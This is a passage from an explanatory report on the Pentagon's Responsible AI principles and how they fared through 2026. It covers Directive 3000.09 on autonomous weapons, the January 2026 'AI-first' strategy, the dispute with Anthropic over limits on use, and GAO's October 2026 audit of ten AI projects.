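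A team first identifies the people the system will affect and plans how to consult them. It then writes "statements of concern", each describing something that could go wrong, and proposes steps to reduce each risk and ways to measure whether those steps work. Before deployment, the team checks that it has dealt with every statement, lists the failures it expects, and decides how to detect them and how to roll back or stop the system. CDAO's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire* requires the team to name who handles each job, such as sorting incident reports or testing how people could misuse the system.

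Some of the Toolkit's questions address the problems that the Defense Innovation Unit had found. For a purchased system, the CDAO asks whether the buyer and vendor have budgeted for continuous monitoring and retraining, and whether they have agreed who is accountable if the system fails. These are good questions, but using the Toolkit is voluntary, so a team with no monitoring budget can skip them.

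### How the principles reached weapons

In January 2023, the Department revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The revision kept the 2012 standard of "appropriate" human judgment and added the five principles by name. It requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with both the principles and the Pathway.

An autonomous weapon also needs approval from senior officials at two points, unless an exemption applies. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, it needs a second approval from the same group, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Deputy Secretary can waive this senior review for urgent military need,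 but not the legal review.

The reviewers consider the AI principles at both points. CDAO's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, a set of briefing slides, lists as one of the Toolkit's priorities helping projects demonstrate consistency for these reviews. A weapons team can skip the Toolkit, but it still has to satisfy the reviewers another way.

The Directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

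- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected;
- human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they target objects such as missiles and not people;
- human-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects, an exemption new in 2023;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against objects.

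These weapons still have to meet the principles if they contain AI, but the senior panel does not check that they do. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the broadest. A human may select every target and still depend on a classifier to find and label the candidates, and that classifier can have all the faults the Board worried about. The Directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, although the Board had warned about AI cyber systems reacting to each other.

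### The political declaration of 2023

The Board had argued that American practice would influence other countries. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it issued a revised text that November. By the end of 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

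Much of the declaration's November text closely follows the Pentagon's wording on unintended bias, auditable methods, well-defined uses, lifelong testing and the ability to deactivate a system. It also calls for senior oversight of high-consequence uses and training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, neither of which the five principles mention.

The February version included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version did not. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors, so its effect depends on whether governments copy its terms into their own rules.

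### What is binding, and what Congress enacted

The instruments differ a good deal in legal force:

| Instrument | Legal standing | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Memoranda of February 2020 and May 2021 | Orders to the Department's own personnel | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary |
| The Pathway, June 2022 | Strategy that assigns tasks to Pentagon offices | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary |
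| Defense Innovation Unit guidelines, 2021 | Guidance, binding on a company only through a contract | The Unit |
| The Toolkit, 2023 | Voluntary | The CDAO |
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | Standing policy that binds the Department's components | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary, who must then notify Congress |
| Political declaration, 2023 | Not legally binding | The participating states |
| Section 235, fiscal 2021 | Statute | Congress |

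Section 235 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 comes closest to putting ethical AI into law, but it did not enact the five principles. It gave the Secretary 180 days to assess whether the Department had the ability, resources and expertise to ensure that the AI it acquired was "ethically and responsibly developed", and then to brief Congress. Because the section required only an assessment and a briefing, the Department could have complied even if it reported that it lacked all three.

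The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to tell Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress would learn if the Pentagon loosened its weapons policy, but neither provision prevents it from doing so.

Even the Department's internal rules were incomplete. Hicks had ordered a charter for the CDAO by 1 June 2022. Two years after that deadline, the charter and the instruction for carrying it out were still drafts, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (November 2024). Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the Department and a shortage of staff to publish policy. Officials in the CDAO and the chief information officer's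 office agreed that the lack of final documents had caused confusion about the CDAO's role.

This mattered for the principles because the Pathway put the CDAO in charge of them. An office without a settled charter is poorly placed to insist that an armed service redo its tests. The Inspector General recommended finishing both documents and a plan for carrying out the Department's 2023 AI adoption strategy. The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed, but it produced an approved plan and said the instruction would follow.

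The Inspector General had also planned to examine how the CDAO buys and develops AI, but dropped this to focus on the missing policy. The evaluation therefore did not test whether any AI project followed the five principles. The charter eventually took effect, and in October 2026 GAO cited it as the source of the CDAO's authority.

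## A new meaning for responsible AI, and a check on practice, 2025–2026

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made the CDAO, the office in charge of the principles, report to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, instead of directly to him. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025), Feinberg also gave Michael 60 days to write a new AI strategy and three months to recommend changes to the CDAO's charter.

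The CDAO (2025) said the move would "accelerate Department-wide AI transformation", and a defence official told Breaking Defense that it would add no layers of review. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the move "an effective demotion". Shanahan, who had led the JAIC, thought the troops would conclude that AI was not a priority. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, called the move risky because the Pentagon was already too slow to spread AI.

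These critics wanted more AI sooner, and their complaint had little to do with ethics. But the CDAO depends on the armed services to pay for Responsible AI from their own budgets, and it probably has less influence over them when it doesn't report directly to the Deputy Secretary. The Congressional Research Service cited the Defense Innovation Unit as a precedent. Senior officials reportedly thought the same reporting line had "impeded" the Unit's influence, and Congress then ordered its director to report directly to the Secretary.

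### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a six-page strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. The Department of War (2026) set up seven "pace-setting projects". One gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian personnel. Another develops AI agents for battle management, up to and including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

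Under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth gave these orders:

- The Department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. The section names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as having no place in the Department.
- It must use models free from vendors' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.
- Within 90 days, the CDAO must set benchmarks for a model's objectivity, as a primary criterion for buying it.
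- Within 180 days, which meant by 8 July 2026, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.
- The CDAO must bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

Almost all of this concerns which models the Department buys and on what terms. The five principles mostly concern what the Department does with AI, including who exercises judgment, what gets tested and who can shut a system down, but the section on Responsible AI covers none of those subjects.

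Hegseth presented the strategy on 12 January at SpaceX's site in Texas. "Gone are the days of equitable AI", he said, according to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He said responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the Department. The Department would judge models only on whether they are accurate, relevant to the mission and free of ideological constraints on lawful military use.

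"Equitable" is also the name of a principle that the Pentagon adopted during President Trump's first term. Hegseth did not mention it, and the principle's text has no ideological content beyond a promise to minimise unintended bias. A classifier that keeps mistaking one community's farm lorries for missile launchers has a technical fault, and an engineer could still justify checking for it under the new definition because the classifier is not "factually accurate". But a model can score well on average while its errors fall on one group, and an officer who had heard the speech might hesitate to ask for the extra test that would reveal this.

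### What remains in force

The strategy does not name or repeal the five principles. In October 2026, GAO still defined Responsible AI as the Department's way of implementing them, and treated the January memorandum as the latest in a series of guidance documents. Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the principles. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from April 2026, cites both Hegseth's strategy and the Pentagon's 2023 AI adoption strategy as its authority, so at least one military department regards the older policy as valid. The best reading is that the principles remain Department policy until a Secretary withdraws them, though the order to align existing guidance could change how offices apply them well before then.

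The strategy also created a way to bypass them. Michael was to establish a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". The five principles, the six tenets, the Pathway and the Toolkit are all non-statutory. The board cannot waive the law of war or acts of Congress. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", along with contracting and hiring. It does not require the board to publish its waivers or assess their risks. It is less clear whether the board could waive the senior review of autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 reserves that waiver for the Deputy Secretary.

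Some of the strategy's other orders help the principles and some work against them:

- Responsible: each pace-setting project has a single accountable leader, which is clearer than many Pentagon arrangements. The monthly reports focus on speed of deployment, so that leader may answer for delay more than for harm.
- Traceable: programme managers must obtain enough documentation for another company to connect its products without the original contractor's help. An auditor would also need to know where the data came from and how the model works.
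- Reliable: the CDAO must arrange for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. Each new model needs new tests, and two months after the strategy appeared the Pentagon was still looking for a system to run them.
- Governable: nothing in the strategy forbids a shutdown mechanism. Agents that pass work to each other across the kill chain will make one harder to build.

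Hegseth said in the speech that the Department had "killed" the approval process that the tenet on requirements validation relied on, and that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council now ranks operational problems instead of "paper requirements". The Department therefore needs another way to bring responsible AI into the design of new systems, but the strategy does not provide one.

### The argument over speed

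In the strategy, the Department of War treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. In the speech, Hegseth said that the Pentagon had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran a wartime arms race, and that committees had coordinated without ever deciding anything.

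The Responsible AI programme's history supports part of this complaint, since the Pathway came out eight months late and the CDAO's charter took even longer. There is also a safety argument for speed. If new models are more robust than old ones, as the strategy assumes, a unit that tests an upgrade for a year is using the less robust model in the meantime. Troops can also die because they lack a tool, even though no accident report will list the delay as the cause.

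Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) objected that the strategy does not mention ethical use. It read the "any lawful use" clause as holding AI only to the legal standard for force in general, and said that commanders may interpret the Department's stricter existing policy on human control differently or ignore it. This partly misreads the clause, which restricts what a vendor can forbid. Directive 3000.09 still binds the Department, whatever its contracts permit, although the directive requires only "appropriate" human judgment, a looser standard than the "meaningful human control" that Defense One describes. The article's stronger point is that a standard of lawfulness protects people only if the Department follows the law, which it noted a growing number of lawmakers doubted after attacks on unarmed boats.

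The two sides also disagree about whether safeguards slow adoption. The Pathway held that troops take up AI faster when they trust it, while the strategy treats many checks as obstacles. Each view probably fits some projects. A month of testing would not be worthwhile just to stop a chatbot from drafting a bad memo that wastes an hour of someone's time. But if a targeting system picks out a school, nobody can undo the strike, and other units may stop using the system. The strategy gives no estimate of either risk and applies the same rule to both cases. The Defense Innovation Board's proposal to sort uses of AI by risk would have let the Pentagon move fast on the chatbot without rushing the targeting system.

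### The dispute with Anthropic

A dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, broke out in February 2026 and soon tested the order to refuse vendors' limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the definitions in Directive 3000.09 featured in the dispute.

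The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company filed its petition for rehearing on 13 October. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

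The case is about how the government may treat a supplier, not which military uses of AI are acceptable. If vendors cannot set limits on use, that second decision falls to Congress, the courts and the Department. There is a good argument for this arrangement. Voters do not elect a company's executives, and a commander needs to know that a tool will not stop working over a dispute about its terms of use.

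The Department can easily change its own limits, which also cover little of what Anthropic was asking for. The five principles allow autonomous weapons under certain conditions and do not mention surveillance. The Pentagon had asked for ethics principles in 2018 in response to Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. In 2026 it labelled Anthropic a risk in response to the company's conditions.

### New contract terms and a new command

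The Pentagon issued guidance on buying AI on 20 October 2026. It carries out a 2025 executive order that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the guidance contains three templates: a memorandum for choosing how much transparency a purchase needs, instructions to bidders on what documents to provide, and wording for the contract. Components may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase, but they must comply with the White House's directives.

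Some of this would also serve the older principles. Under the executive order, models should acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete, which would help intelligence analysts a good deal. The guidance also makes documentation, which auditors need, part of a vendor's bid. But the Pentagon has to collect only enough of it to judge truthfulness and neutrality. The executive order covers only language models, so a classifier that finds targets in drone video would fall outside it. Harper's account does not mention the "any lawful use" clause, which was due in contracts by July.

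Directive 3000.09 may change too. In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, the president directed the Secretary to issue an update within 90 days and to review the policy every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. CSIS also wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that runs a whole kill chain. That would address a gap, since agents that choose targets and pass them on could matter more than the autonomy of any single drone.

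The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. It matters whether the update keeps the reference to the five principles, because the directive is the strongest Department rule that applies them to weapons.

Demand for such weapons is about to grow. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027, though it needs legislation from Congress. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly. Vincent lists deadlines for robotics careers, new buying powers and the choice of a commander, but none for testing or the AI principles. A single headquarters could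 apply the principles more consistently than several services do, if it is given that responsibility.

### The October 2026 audit

GAO's report of 14 October 2026 is the best public evidence on whether projects follow the Responsible AI programme. A Senate committee had requested it in a 2024 report. GAO surveyed 10 components about one AI project each. The components were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

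NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) give the main answers:

| Question | Answers from the 10 officials |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Did the project's requirements align with the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
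| Would monitoring continue after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Had the component set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | Nine yes |

The six officials who had found risks were doing what the programme asks of them. The four who had found none are more worrying, unless their projects were harmless or had barely begun. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage. An official who does not know about monitoring may arrange it later, but the answer is consistent with what the Defense Innovation Unit saw in 2022, when military customers rarely set money aside for monitoring.

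GAO's sample of 10 projects shows that these gaps exist, but is too small to show how common they are. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the real number was higher. Even if GAO had picked the 10 projects at random from a large pool, four answers out of 10 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%, at the 95% confidence level. GAO warned against generalising from the survey. The officials surveyed were also assessing their own projects, which gave them a reason to answer favourably.

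The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, the day Feinberg moved the CDAO. GAO updated its project summaries until March 2026, but the answers in the table describe practice before the move and before Hegseth's strategy, so neither can explain them. The survey did not test whether any system was traceable or free of unintended bias. Its questions were mainly about the tenets, which Czyz described as "a memo, right, at the end of the day" and not a formal instruction.

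The findings about the central programme do not depend on the sample. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Working Council, which is supposed to coordinate the components, did not meet from late 2024, before the change of administration, until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said the council could have helped with problems they had during those months. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and struggled to learn how others were doing the work.

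A 2023 memorandum also allowed the CDAO 10 Responsible AI posts, including an AI ethicist. The office had filled three by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest while it restructured after the move. In April 2026, nearly four years after Hicks signed the Pathway, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were unfinished. Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force reported that it could not learn enough about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. More staff could probably fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires contracts that make companies disclose more.

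GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter, with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. It had carried out neither by 22 October, and it did not respond when NPR asked when it would.
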